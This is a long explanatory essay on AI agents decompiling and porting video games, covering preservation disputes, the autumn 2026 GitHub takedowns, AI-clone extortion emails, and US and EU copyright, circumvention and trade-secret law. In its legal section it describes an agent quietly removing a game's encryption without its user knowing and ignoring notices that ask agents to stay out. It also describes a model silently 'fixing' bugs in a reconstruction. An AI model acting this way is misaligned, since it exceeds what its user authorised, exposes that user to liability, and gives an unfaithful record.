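VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) describes the community as divided over AI and says supporters point to its speed. DarioSamo, who led a fan-made PC port of Banjo-Kazooie, had recently disowned an AI-assisted port of its sequel and called the use of AI "a race to the bottom". One answer to the complaint about forks is that people who publish open-source code invite others to copy it. Players may also not care who finishes a version they have waited six years for.

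But copying may not help a project even when it is permitted. VGC quotes Encounter as saying that some projects avoid AI for legal or ethical reasons, while others use it but don't want unchecked contributions. People who fork a project and ignore either preference can leave the original team with less reason to continue, and that team may include the only people who understand the code. Encounter also acknowledged that the attention had brought in some sincere contributors, so the effect on any one project could be good or bad.

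### Is a rebuilt game a preserved game?

Koebler lists several groups who decompile games, including archivists who want to recreate lost code and speedrunners looking for time-saving glitches. A reconstruction that satisfies one group may be useless to another.

The best argument for using agents is accuracy. A complete matching reconstruction reproduces the shipped program exactly, bugs included, and anyone with the original can confirm it. A port may not behave the same way. If a model silently fixes an overflow that lets a character walk through a wall, most players will be pleased, but speedrunners lose the bug they wanted to study and historians get a false record. Archives need to keep the original binary even if they also have the source code, because nobody can test a reconstruction without the binary.

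Readers cannot tell from matching bytes where the names and comments came from. A researcher who finds a function called `meets_arena_level` in 2050 will want to know whether the game's programmers, a volunteer or a model chose that name. Some games shipped with leftover debugging information, so a reconstruction may mix the studio's original names with guesses. Projects could record these origins as they work, along with which model they used and which reference material it had access to. Adding the records later would be much harder, but people trying to quickly raise the percentage of code that matches have little reason to keep them.

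Ports also need maintenance, since one that runs on today's version of Windows may fail on the next. Readable source code makes them easier to repair, and a future agent might do it cheaply. A static recompilation is less flexible. Encounter regards a quick one as functional only at a basic level, with no practical way to add features. A volunteer who spent four years on a game is also more likely to answer a bug report than someone who finished a fork in a weekend and moved on, although volunteers abandon projects too.

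Reconstruction improves access to old games only to a limited extent. Most of these projects leave out the art, music and other copyrighted material, so players must supply their own copy of the game. That keeps the projects further from piracy, but it doesn't help someone who never owned a game that shops stopped selling in 2002. American libraries can't solve this problem either, because their exemption still excludes remote access to games.

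The loss of the community is harder to measure. Volunteers learned how old compilers behaved, wrote the comparison tools that agents now use, and taught newcomers by reviewing their code. Agents can use that knowledge, and Kuna shows that they can help extend it. It is uncertain whether they will keep producing it without people who care about a particular console. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* frames the dispute as one about collaboration, which seems right because almost nobody involved argues against deciphering the games.

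### When the publisher turns off the server

Decompiling the player's copy of an online game may not be enough to restore the game. The copy contains the graphics and controls, but the server may determine who wins a fight or what a treasure chest contains. If the arena game's server checks each player's level, the seven bytes of the test are only on the publisher's computer. Volunteers then have to reconstruct the server from its messages, preferably recorded while it still runs.

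Ubisoft's racing game The Crew became the best-known case. Ubisoft switched off the game's servers on 31 March 2024, and even people who had always played alone could no longer start it. Fans spent more than a year building a replacement server and released it in September 2025.

The closure led Ross Scott, who makes videos about games, to start the Stop Killing Games campaign. It asks governments to require publishers to leave games playable when support ends. Publishers would not have to run servers forever or give up their copyright. They could release a final update that removes the need for a server, or provide software that lets players run their own.

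The campaign's European petition gathered about 1.3 million verified signatures, and its organisers submitted it to the European Commission in January 2026. The Commission must reply to such a petition within six months, but it does not have to propose a law.

Video Games Europe, which represents publishers, objects that private servers would lack publishers' safeguards for players' data and against illegal content, and could leave rightholders liable for what happens on them. It also argues that the requirement would make many games prohibitively expensive to build, because they are designed to depend on a server. The cost argument is much stronger for games already on sale than for those whose developers know about the requirement from the start. A server may contain components the publisher licensed from other companies and has no right to give away, but a studio can plan around that before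 it signs the licences.

In Britain, a petition with nearly 190,000 signatures led to a parliamentary debate in November 2025. The government said it had no plans to change consumer law on this issue. Sellers must describe their products accurately but have no specific duty to keep an old game working.

Since January 2025, California law has required sellers that invite people to "buy" a digital game to make clear that they are getting a licence, unless they can download a permanent copy that works offline. Buyers may be better informed, but a game that depends on a server still stops working when the server shuts down. AB 1921, a California bill introduced in February 2026, went further, proposing that publishers give 60 days' notice before ending a service that a game needs, and then offer players a refund, a patch or a version that works without the service.

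A refund would leave nothing to preserve. The other two options would spare volunteers most of the reverse engineering, because the publisher already has the server code they would otherwise have to infer from recorded messages. For games that closed before any such duty existed, players usually have only recordings and old binaries. If nobody recorded a game's traffic, it may be impossible to restore with any decompiler.

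## Clones, cracks and takedown notices, October to December 2026

In autumn 2026 people also used AI agents to copy and port games that were still on sale. Companies responded with takedown notices, which are formal demands for a website to remove material that infringes copyright. Many went to GitHub, where programmers keep their projects in folders called repositories. In November and the first days of December, notices from two companies covered about 111,000 repositories, but 102,000 of those belonged to a single tool that unlocks paid features in an app and has no reported link to AI.

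News reports often call all of this piracy. It includes four different activities, and not all of them involve decompilation.

### Published source, ports, imitations and cracks

Several small studios found their games' source code on GitHub. Mega Crit, which makes the card game Slay the Spire 2, complained about a repository that it said contained the game's private code, art, music and text, according to *Хотели ИИ — получили ИИ-клоны Minecraft, Call of Duty и Fortnite* (Antipov, 2026). *Microsoft And Epic Games Suddenly Agree That AI Is Theft* (Parker, 2026) lists similar notices over RimWorld and Celeste and calls the three games "blameless victims of vibe-coding" (having a model write code from plain instructions).

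Publishing a game's code like this doesn't require AI, though it does require decompilation unless someone leaks the source. All three games are written largely in C#, and a compiled C# program normally retains the names of its functions and types, so ordinary decompilers have long produced readable code from such games. Years before AI agents existed, Mega Crit Games (2018) complained to GitHub about a repository containing "the entirety of my game decompiled". AI probably makes more difference to the next step, moving the code to a phone or a browser.

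Other people made ports, some with the original art and sound. In early October, Grand Theft Auto V became playable in a web browser, on a site that disappeared within hours. Developers soon turned that version into apps for phones and Macs. Van der Sar's *Take-Two Targets Hundreds of GTA V Mobile Ports on GitHub* reports Take-Two's claim that one repository offered the full game as a 21.2-gigabyte download. A port can start from decompiled code, a static recompilation or leaked source code. Unconfirmed reports attribute the GTA V port partly to a leak.

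Microsoft sent notices over browser versions of Minecraft, Call of Duty and Halo. One Minecraft notice concerned Eaglercraft, a project older than the current AI tools. Microsoft complained that Eaglercraft copied the game's code and bypassed its licence check.

An imitation copies how a game looks and plays without using its code, so making one doesn't require decompilation. A model can work from a free demo or a trailer. Outsiders can't always tell an imitation from a port. Parker describes the Fortnite project that Epic Games acted against as a port, but a social media post reproduced in the same article calls it a recreation. The owner of another repository presented the project as an independent version of Minecraft, but Microsoft said it found more than 2,000 of the game's own files in the repository.

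Removing copy protection lets people use a program, or its paid features, without paying. Denuvo's lawsuit against Voices38 and the notice over Wand-Enhancer both concern this kind of work. Wand is an app that gives players advantages such as infinite health in single-player games, and Wand-Enhancer makes it treat free users as paying ones. Wand's code ships largely as JavaScript text, so Wand-Enhancer's developer may not have needed a decompiler.

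AI may be making protection easier to remove. GPT-6 Astra's results on the protected programs in SRE-Bench make that plausible, but the public cases are much weaker evidence. People were already unlocking Wand's paid features in 2024, and Voices38's patches do not show how much of the work a model did, if any.

The main notices, most of them from GitHub's public record, were:

| Date | Complaint from | Target |
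|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Mega Crit | Source code and art of Slay the Spire 2 |
| 10 October | Epic Games | Browser version of Fortnite |
| 12 October | Ludeon Studios | Published code of RimWorld |
| 12 October | Microsoft | Browser builds of Minecraft |
| 14 October | Maddy Makes Games | Published code of Celeste |
| 18 November | Take-Two | Ports of Grand Theft Auto V: four notices, probably several hundred repositories |
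| November | WeMod, maker of Wand | Wand-Enhancer: 102,000 repositories |
| 24 November | Take-Two | Leonida, a port of Grand Theft Auto VI: 3,007 repositories |
| 1 December | Take-Two | Two more ports of Grand Theft Auto VI: about 6,100 repositories |

### From notice to counter-notice

Section 512 of US copyright law protects a website from liability for its users' infringement if the site promptly removes material after a valid notice, so sites have a strong reason to comply with notices.

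The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the material and declares a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful. GitHub checks that the notice is complete, usually gives the project's owner a chance to make changes, and then disables the repository. The project's owner can answer with a counter-notice, which must include a name and address, a sworn statement that the removal was a mistake, and consent to be sued in a federal court. GitHub restores the project 10 to 14 business days later unless the copyright owner goes to court.

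TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* describes a successful counter-notice. The mod's developers told GitHub that their repository contained only their own code, which runs alongside a copy of the game the player has already installed. Take-Two didn't sue, and GitHub restored the repository.

GitHub does not decide who is right, and states beside the notices it publishes that a notice "does not mean that the content was unlawful or wrong". It does screen claims that a project circumvents a digital lock. *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請* (松本, 2026) reports that, for the two ports in the December notices, GitHub found too little information to support Take-Two's circumvention claim but accepted its copyright claims. GitHub had reached the same conclusion in 2024 about a notice from WeMod.

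Any user can fork, or copy, a public repository. If a project and its forks total more than 100 repositories, and the complainant alleges that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original, GitHub may act against all of them at once. WeMod's notice named only four files, but Van der Sar points out in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* that it affected more than twice as many repositories as all of GitHub's takedowns in 2025, which affected 47,228. The number was probably so high because the tool's instructions had told each user to build a copy in a fork.

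The takedown procedure works poorly when there are many copies. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* asks complainants to investigate, consult a lawyer and try contacting the user first. A studio of three people can do that once or twice, but not every week. GitHub also forbids users from reposting the same material without going through the proper process. But a model can rewrite the code quickly, and then someone has to judge whether it still counts as the same material.

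The rule for large networks saves the complainant work but shifts some of it to fork owners. Even an owner whose fork contained nothing unlawful has to give a publisher their home address and risk a lawsuit to get the fork back.

### Grand Theft Auto VI, two days after release

Grand Theft Auto VI went on sale for the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles on 19 November. According to Take-Two, someone distributed stolen files from the Xbox version the next day. On 21 November a project called Leonida appeared, offering to recompile the game for PCs. The project lasted three days (Output Lag, *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days*, 2026).

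Leonida contained no game files and told users to supply their own, according to 2game.info's *GTA VIの非公式PC移植をGitHubが一斉停止 Take-Twoの通知で3,007件* (2026). Many preservation projects do the same, which is easier to defend when players can copy a game from a cartridge they own. Take-Two called Leonida's instruction "intentionally misleading", arguing that the timing made it obvious which files the project meant. Several developers of Grand Theft Auto V ports had used a similar disclaimer, which was also weak because the "own copy" they required was data from the unofficial browser version, which nobody could have bought in that form.

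Take-Two also argued that such disclaimers don't automatically protect developers who knowingly help others infringe, an argument that would apply to more projects. Rockstar, the Take-Two studio that makes the games, had also updated its mod rules in September to forbid altering a game to run on a platform where it has not been officially released. Under those rules, even a player with a lawful console copy may not port the game to such a platform.

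Porting continued after the takedown. Foxhound is based on one of the ports that Take-Two targeted in December. Its developer reported using up the weekly Claude allowance their employer had provided. The employer then cut off access to Claude Code, and another Reddit user offered a replacement subscription.

Publishers also object to ports of much older games. The creators of an unofficial PC port of Tekken 6, a 2009 console game, withdrew it at Bandai Namco's request, Zotomayor (2026) reported on 4 December in *Tekken 6 unofficial PC port taken down following request from Bandai Namco*.

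### Threats over games nobody has released

In October several independent developers received emails threatening to copy their games with AI and release the copies first unless they paid, TweakPC's *KI-Erpressung* (2026) reported. One Japanese developer faced a demand for about $200, according to 稲川's *「200ドル相当を払わなければクローンゲームを先に公開する」* (2026). Output Lag's *Valve won’t ban AI-made games* (2026) names Dragon's Chronicles, Iron Pilgrim and Circusar as games involved in such cases.

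A sender who has not built a copy can make the same threat, and the developer cannot easily tell whether the copy exists. If a copy did appear first, buyers might mistake the original for the clone.

Some developers now show less of their work. The maker of Project Solaris announced plans to cut back on twice-weekly progress posts, according to *AIクローンゲームを先に出すぞと“身代金”要求* (松本, 2026). The demo of Spookitchen, a Korean cooking game, came down because of fears about clones. In *Game Developers Fear That Thieving AI Vibecoders Will Make Free Game Demos* (Grayson, 2026), one developer called being unable to work in the open "a real blow". Showing less hurts developers even if nobody ever clones their games, because small studios rely on demos and progress posts to find buyers.

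Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, answered developers' questions at an event on 27 October. Its representative Tom Giardino had not heard of the emails. He called them a matter for investigators but asked developers to report cases so Valve could look into them. Valve will not restrict AI-made games, because it does not want to dictate which tools developers use. It advised studios to keep adding features and, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve says devs can fight AI clones on Steam*, to avoid relying on one mechanic that is easy to copy.

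Valve is probably right not to ban AI tools, since honest developers use them and cloners could lie about using them. But its advice to keep customers loyal suits games that already have players, and the extortionist threatens to publish before an unreleased game has any. Steam's records of when each developer put up a store page or a demo would be more useful, because they are good evidence of who came first.

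Lawyers have also started helping studios whose games have been cloned with AI. On 10 November, Deviant Legal published a guide for them that answers basic legal questions and sets out possible responses (Steininger, 2026, *Deviant Legal Publishes Legal Guide For Studios Whose Games Got AI Cloned*).

### What the numbers count

None of the figures for the autumn measures lost sales. GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) points out that the total for Leonida is the number of repositories in the network, not the number of people who played. Some forks may be untouched copies that nobody opened. Leonida's Discord server had nearly 180,000 members, according to Free Press Journal's *GTA 6 Unofficial PC Version Taken Down*, but joining is free and many members may only have been curious.

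Parker counts "hundreds" of notices against AI-powered ports and similar projects. That suggests a real increase, though publishers may also be watching more closely. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* describes a rise that began before the autumn.

Better evidence on revenue predates the wave. In a 2024 study of 86 games protected by Denuvo, William Volckmann estimated that piracy cost a game about 20 percent of its revenue if someone cracked it in the first week, and almost nothing if the protection lasted 12 weeks. He measured sales indirectly because publishers rarely release weekly figures.

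If ports follow the same pattern, a free version of Tekken 6 costs its publisher very little, while a port of a two-day-old game could cost a lot. Take-Two has no PC sales of Grand Theft Auto VI to lose yet, but a port might lead some players to skip the console version or not buy a PC version later.

The study is a poor guide to the effect on small studios, because most games with Denuvo come from large publishers. A studio that depends on one game has more to lose and fewer people to look for copies. Valve could measure the effect by comparing a game's weekly sales before and after a clone or a free port appeared.

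Courts have not filled the gap, because few of these disputes have reached them. VGC's *Take-Two files subpoenas asking Microsoft and Discord for records* reported that Take-Two sought the records in August, but it was trying to identify someone who had leaked material from Grand Theft Auto VI. WeMod's anti-piracy agent said it had prepared evidence for legal proceedings over Wand-Enhancer and named GitHub as a possible target, but Van der Sar had found no federal lawsuit.

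### Hypocrisy and overreach

Many players have little sympathy for the publishers. Parker found the word "karma" in many comment sections. Parker accuses Microsoft and Epic of hypocrisy for promoting AI while fighting what people make with it. Microsoft sells the AI assistant Copilot, and Epic released a store launcher in October that Parker describes as vibe-coded. Parker does not accuse the studios behind Slay the Spire 2, RimWorld and Celeste, whose games contain no AI-generated content.

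Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, replied that copying Fortnite without permission and training models on protected material are separate questions. Epic still forbids such copying but is reconsidering its limits on using Unreal Engine output to train AI, according to Antipov. Sweeney's distinction answers the simplest version of the complaint, since a company can use AI to write code without giving up the rights to its games. It is less convincing as a defence of companies that trained their models on other people's work without asking.

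Modders' complaints about overreach concern the takedown procedure more than AI. The Video Game History Foundation has documented "an avalanche" of notices about Cookie's Bustle, an obscure Japanese game. They came from Graceware, a company that the foundation doubts ever acquired the rights. The law lets people sue a sender who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing, but a hobbyist who loses a repository for a few weeks rarely has enough at stake to justify paying a lawyer.

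## How existing law applies when a model does the decompiling

As of December 2026, no court had ruled on a program that an AI agent decompiled, so lawyers have to reason from cases about human engineers. Because courts decided those cases mostly on what the engineers did with the code, much of their reasoning still applies when a model does the decompiling.

Suppose Nadia, an American, owns the 2004 PC game with the arena from the earlier examples, and it no longer starts on current versions of Windows. She has an agent decompile it, and after two weeks the agent has C code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the program on her disc. Nadia publishes the code on GitHub under an open-source licence. She leaves out the art and sound, which players must copy from their own discs. Other programmers use her code to make a version for phones.

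### Copies for analysis and copies for the public

To decompile a program, the agent copies it from the disc, sends parts of it to an AI company's servers and saves thousands of decompiled functions. In Sega v. Accolade, the Ninth Circuit allowed necessary copies like these so that people could learn what machine code does. Someone who reads an agent's summary also learns this. In Sony v. Connectix, the same court did not object to the number of copies the engineers made.

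The copies on the AI company's servers raise a less familiar legal question. A court could treat the company like a consultant Nadia had hired. That comparison no longer fits if the company keeps the code to train its next model, because that training does nothing for her project.

Nadia's bigger problem is that she published the decompiled code. If she had kept it to herself and studied it only to write a separate program that edits saved characters, her position would be much like Accolade's. But the rulings for Accolade and Connectix excused copies that stayed out of the finished product, whereas Nadia released the decompiled code as her product.

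Copyright gives the publisher control over adaptations as well as copies, and the American statute counts translations as adaptations. Nadia could answer that the publisher's programmers did not write the names in her code, and that copyright does not protect what a program does. Many American courts decide such disputes with a method from Computer Associates v. Altai (1992). The judge breaks the original program down into levels of detail, removes everything that copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and code dictated by efficiency or compatibility, and compares what is left with the program accused of infringing.

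That filtering would remove the arena test, because there are only a few sensible ways to check whether a level is at least 50, and anyone may write one. But a game has thousands of functions, and its programmers chose how to divide up the work, organise a player's record and order the steps of a fight. Code that compiles to identical bytes reproduces many of those choices. The exact match that lets an archivist trust the reconstruction is also the publisher's best evidence, because anyone can compile Nadia's code and get the publisher's program back. A looser reconstruction would be somewhat easier to defend, but it could still need the publisher's permission, just as a free translation of a novel needs the novelist's.

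Nadia would therefore also need a fair use defense for publishing the code. In her favor, she charges nothing, the game is no longer on sale, and she left out the art. But the Supreme Court held in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023) that a use is harder to excuse when it serves the same purpose as the original, and most people would compile her code to play the game. Her case would also be weaker if the publisher were planning a remastered edition. An archive that showed the code only to researchers would probably have a better case.

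Nadia's open-source licence can pass on only the rights she has, so if her code infringes, the programmers' phone version probably does too, even if they believed her. A court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Because awards are per work, Nadia would face one award for the game however many people downloaded it.

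### Take-Two's suit over two older games

The closest real dispute involved volunteers who worked without AI agents to reconstruct the code of Grand Theft Auto III and Grand Theft Auto: Vice City. Their projects, re3 and reVC, ran on modern computers, fixed bugs and added widescreen support. GitHub removed them after a notice from Take-Two, then restored them when the developers sent counter-notices. Take-Two sued in 2021.

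PC Gamer's *Take-Two dismisses lawsuit against Grand Theft Auto modders* reports that Take-Two accused the developers of unlawfully copying, adapting and distributing its source code, and accused three of them of knowingly misrepresenting the repositories' contents in sworn counter-notices. A counter-notice that gets a project back online can therefore lead to a second claim against the person who signed it.

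GTA BOOM, a fan site, reported that Take-Two sought $300,000, the maximum statutory award for two works. Xfire reported that the modders described their work as improvements to existing code. In doing so they conceded a good deal, since improving someone's code normally means adapting it.

The case ended in April 2023 without a ruling on these questions. Take-Two permanently dropped its claims against the four named developers but kept the right to sue the ten unnamed ones again. Each side paid its own costs. Take-Two did not say whether the parties had settled. PC Gamer suggested that the official remasters of the two games might have made the suit redundant. Nadia would be an easier target than the developers of re3 and reVC were, because their versions were not byte-for-byte matches.

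### Locks, notices and licence terms

Section 1201 matters if Nadia's disc has an access lock. Many PC games of that period came with copy protection that encrypted the program, and owning the disc would not entitle her to decrypt it. The exemption for abandoned games helps an individual owner only if the game needed a server that the publisher has since closed.

An agent told to decompile a game might also remove the encryption, as one step among hundreds, without its user knowing. In a civil case, the publisher does not have to show that whoever removed the encryption meant to break the law, so the user could be liable for what the agent did. A court may reduce or waive the damages if the user can show that they had no reason to know.

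Publishers might ask agents to stay away, as SRE-Bench's developers did with notices in their programs, but a New York ruling suggests that such notices do not legally count as access controls. In Ziff Davis v. OpenAI, Judge Stein held in December 2025 that a crawler does not circumvent anything by ignoring robots.txt, a file that website operators use to ask automated visitors to keep out (Sookman, 2025). A notice inside a binary is no more of a barrier, since an agent can read it and continue working.

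The game's installer probably displayed terms that ban reverse engineering. An American court would probably enforce them, as courts did in Bowers v. Baystate and Davidson v. Jung. Nadia would probably be bound even if the agent clicked "I agree", because nearly every state has adopted a model law under which software can form a contract for the person using it, even if no human reads the terms. People who only download her code from GitHub have not agreed to the terms, so the publisher would have to sue them under copyright law instead.

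### ArtCraft and the clean room

Suppose instead that Nadia keeps the decompiled code private. One agent studies the game and writes a description of how it works. A second agent, which never sees the binary, writes a new program from the description.

Altai did something similar by hand in the 1980s. One of its programmers had copied about 30 percent of a product from a former employer's code. When Altai found out, it locked the code away and had eight other programmers rewrite the product from a description of the services it had to provide. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, but the court held that the rewritten one did not infringe.

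No law requires a clean room, but using one provides evidence that any similarities between two programs did not come from copying. Agents can supply part of this evidence better than people can, because a log can show every file the second agent opened. Training is much harder to account for. If volunteers had already published decompiled code for the same game, the second agent's model may have learned from it, and Nadia has no way to check. Running the two jobs in separate sessions of the same model does not help with this.

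The best-known AI clean room involves software that is still on sale. In October 2026, the developer Brandon Thomas drew wide attention with ArtCraft, a set of open-source counterparts to seven Adobe programs, built with Claude Opus 5.5. According to the project, the programs are based on public specifications and observation of how Adobe's software behaves. Its image editor, PhotoCraft, uses Adobe's published specification for Photoshop files. Guadamuz cautions that outsiders do not know how much of the code Claude wrote, how far Thomas directed it, or whether the clean-room process would stand up to scrutiny.

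The programs are not yet serious competition. Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) found them fast and small, but the colour pickers were rough and the page-layout program could not find the computer's fonts until an update. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reported that Thomas had predicted the suite would roughly match Adobe's programs within a month, then admitted that it was not "anywhere close to ready". The suite's own roadmap rates it 45 percent ready for real work.

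If the project's account is accurate, ArtCraft is legally much safer than Nadia's published code. Anyone may write a program that does what Photoshop does. In Lotus v. Borland (1995), a federal appeals court let a company copy the whole menu structure of a rival's spreadsheet. To win a copyright claim over its code, Adobe would have to show that ArtCraft's code resembles it. Adobe keeps most of its current source code secret, so Claude is unlikely to have trained on much of it, although the Computer History Museum published the source of an early version of Photoshop in 2013.

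Patents are a separate risk, and a clean room is no defence to a patent claim because someone can infringe a patent without having seen the inventor's product. This matters more for ArtCraft than for Nadia, since patents generally last 20 years from filing and any on a 2004 game have probably expired.

A court would still need some way to judge whether training had compromised the clean room. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) discuss a related question, whether a model itself contains a copy of a work it was trained on. They expect American courts to find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract from the model. Lemley has represented AI companies in such cases, but he and Cooper call the likely result unsatisfying as policy.

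The same kind of experiment could help Nadia. If determined attempts to extract the old game's code from the model fail, the new program is less likely to contain memorized code. In NEC v. Intel (1989), an engineer working in a clean room produced code that resembled Intel's in places, and the judge took this as evidence that the chip's design, rather than copying, explained the similarities. Nadia could run a similar test by having several models write the program from the same description and seeing which similarities recur. But if the models all trained on the same public repositories, a recurring similarity might come from those repositories.

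The most relevant ruling on a coding model's output did not decide whether that output infringes copyright. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because an AI coding tool could produce code like theirs without their names or licence terms. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the ban on removing such information applies to existing copies, and that leaving it off similar new code is not enough to violate it, according to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry group, filed a brief on the winning side but acknowledges that AI-generated code can still infringe. The programmers had not claimed that the new code infringed their copyright, as EFF (2025) noted, and had not properly raised a theory about the code that went into the models, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*.

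Courts are also still deciding whether companies may train models on other people's work. The Third Circuit ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over Westlaw's content. The court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

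AI companies may themselves have to decide whether to challenge AI rewrites of their code. According to Live in the Future's *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore*, Anthropic accidentally released 512,000 lines of its Claude Code product in March 2026, and within hours a developer had used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core in another language. Anthropic sent takedown notices against direct copies but left the rewrite alone. Tech Jacks Solutions cites a law firm's view that it is unresolved whether such rewrites qualify as clean-room work. Anthropic may have held back for non-legal reasons, such as not wanting to argue against AI-written code in court.

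### Who owns code that a model wrote?

Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, traces the common belief that AI output has no copyright largely to a few American disputes. The most important is Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), in which an applicant had named a machine as the sole author of a picture. A federal appeals court held that an author must be human but did not decide how much a person must contribute when working with a machine. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office protected the human author's text and arrangement but not the individual AI-generated images.

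If code without a human author has no copyright protection, the consequences for the software industry are large. Guadamuz cites Google's report that AI generates 75 percent of its new code. He suggests that either a great deal of software has no copyright, the law will have to change, or existing rules are already flexible enough to protect it. Existing rules could plausibly protect code whose structure engineers plan and whose text they revise, but this seems less likely for code written by an agent that ran unattended for two weeks.

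Thomas can probably claim the parts of ArtCraft he wrote, and perhaps the arrangement of the whole. If Claude wrote the rest without enough human direction, Thomas may be unable to enforce the open-source licence on it, and Adobe could copy that code into Photoshop. AI companies' terms commonly give users whatever rights exist in the output, but those terms cannot create a copyright where none exists.

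Nadia's position is even weaker. The original expression in her code belongs to the publisher, and American law denies protection to any part of an adaptation that uses someone else's work unlawfully. The model also chose many of the new names. If someone copies her project and finishes it first, as happened to the volunteers on decomp.dev, she may have no copyright claim, though the publisher could stop both of them.

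### What AI companies and hosts are liable for

A publisher might prefer to sue the AI company, which has more money than Nadia. If her agent broke an access lock, the publisher could try suing under the ban on circumvention tools and services. But a general-purpose model is not "primarily designed" to break access locks, it has many other commercial uses, and its developer does not market it for unlocking programs. The ban would probably cover a package of scripts sold to make an agent unlock games.

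The ban also covers a "part" of a product. In 321 Studios v. MGM (2004), a federal judge in California stopped sales of DVD-copying software because part of it existed solely to decrypt discs, even though buyers could have lawful reasons for making copies. A publisher might argue that a model's skill at defeating protection is such a part. No one can identify a separate component in the model for that skill, but the argument would be stronger if the developer had trained the model on tasks written to teach it.

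Helping someone infringe copyright is a different claim, called contributory infringement. In Sony v. Universal (1984), the Supreme Court protected the maker of a video recorder because the machine had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. In MGM v. Grokster (2005), it held a file-sharing company liable for actively encouraging infringement, for example by marketing its software to Napster users.

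In Cox v. Sony, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court's majority held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended the infringement, which a claimant can show only if the provider induced it or tailored its service to it. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough. Cox, an internet provider, had received at least 163,148 infringement notices over two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion. All nine justices voted to reverse.

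The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make suits against AI companies harder to win. If the arena game's publisher wrote to an AI company identifying Nadia's account and got no response, the company would probably not be a contributory infringer. The company might be one if it had advertised a service that "turns any game into source code you can share".

Lower courts have to follow the decision, but its reasoning has critics. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had closed off other kinds of liability without good reason. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) write in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the majority mischaracterised precedent and mangled the ordinary meaning of "intent".

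Cox v. Sony leaves other claims open. A company can be vicariously liable for infringement it did not know about if it could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it. Cox avoided vicarious liability because its customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. An AI company has more control than an internet provider, since its model processes each request and can refuse. Its flat-rate subscriptions resemble Cox's fee, but a company that charges by the token earns more as Nadia's project grows. The publisher could also allege that the company itself made infringing copies. In the Ziff Davis case, Judge Stein let claims over infringing AI output go forward, though that early ruling addressed only whether the claims were plausible.

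GitHub had joined an industry brief arguing for the standard the Supreme Court endorsed, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). Sotomayor warned that internet providers would now have little reason to comply with the takedown law. GitHub still disabled tens of thousands of repositories in November. Hosts have reason to comply because doing so keeps their protection against other claims, such as vicarious liability, and leaving a project up would mean taking a legal risk for someone else's code.

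### Trade secrets that ship with the product

The publisher might also claim that the game contained trade secrets, such as the formula that decides whether a blow lands. Trade secret law generally lets her learn such things from a copy she bought. The EU's trade secrets directive allows this only if the buyer has no legally valid duty not to do so, which gives a licence term forbidding it some weight unless the software directive cancels that term.

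American trade secret law protects information only if other people cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. Cheap decompilation could make that harder for a company to show. A former employee accused of taking an algorithm that ships in every copy of a product could cite GPT-6 Astra's low costs on SRE-Bench to argue that anyone might have extracted it cheaply. The company could reply that its program is larger and better protected than those in the benchmark, or that the employee also took comments and test results that no decompiler recovers.

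At least one court has counted automation against a defendant. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that using a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website could be an improper way to acquire trade secrets. Anyone could look up a single quote, but no person could have collected so many by hand. The comparison with decompilation is imperfect, since the federal trade secrets statute expressly says that reverse engineering is not improper.

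Once Nadia publishes the formula, it may no longer be secret, even if she had no right to publish it. In DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner (2004), a California appeals court lifted an order against posting DeCSS, a DVD decryption program, partly because the program had already spread widely.

Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are relying more on trade secrets because they are unsure whether copyright protects AI-written code. At the same time, secrets inside shipped products are becoming easier to extract. Secrets are safest on a server that customers cannot inspect, so some companies may move more of their programs there, which would make old games harder to preserve.

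### The same facts in Europe

If Nadia lived in France, her agent's first step would already be doubtful, because neither Article 6 of the software directive nor the Top System ruling on error correction covers reconstructing a whole game to publish it. Under Article 6 she could write a compatibility layer, a separate program that helps the old game run on a new version of Windows, but she could decompile only the parts of the game that the layer needs. The EU also has no general fair use defence.

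The clean-room version would also be riskier than in the United States if the first agent decompiled the game, because the limits on using what that agent learned apply even if the second agent's code is entirely new. Having the first agent only play the game and take notes would be much safer under the SAS ruling, which also fits ArtCraft's stated method well.

European judges have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies. The same month, an English judge held that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. The Munich approach would give a software publisher a better chance of winning a case against an AI company over memorised source code.

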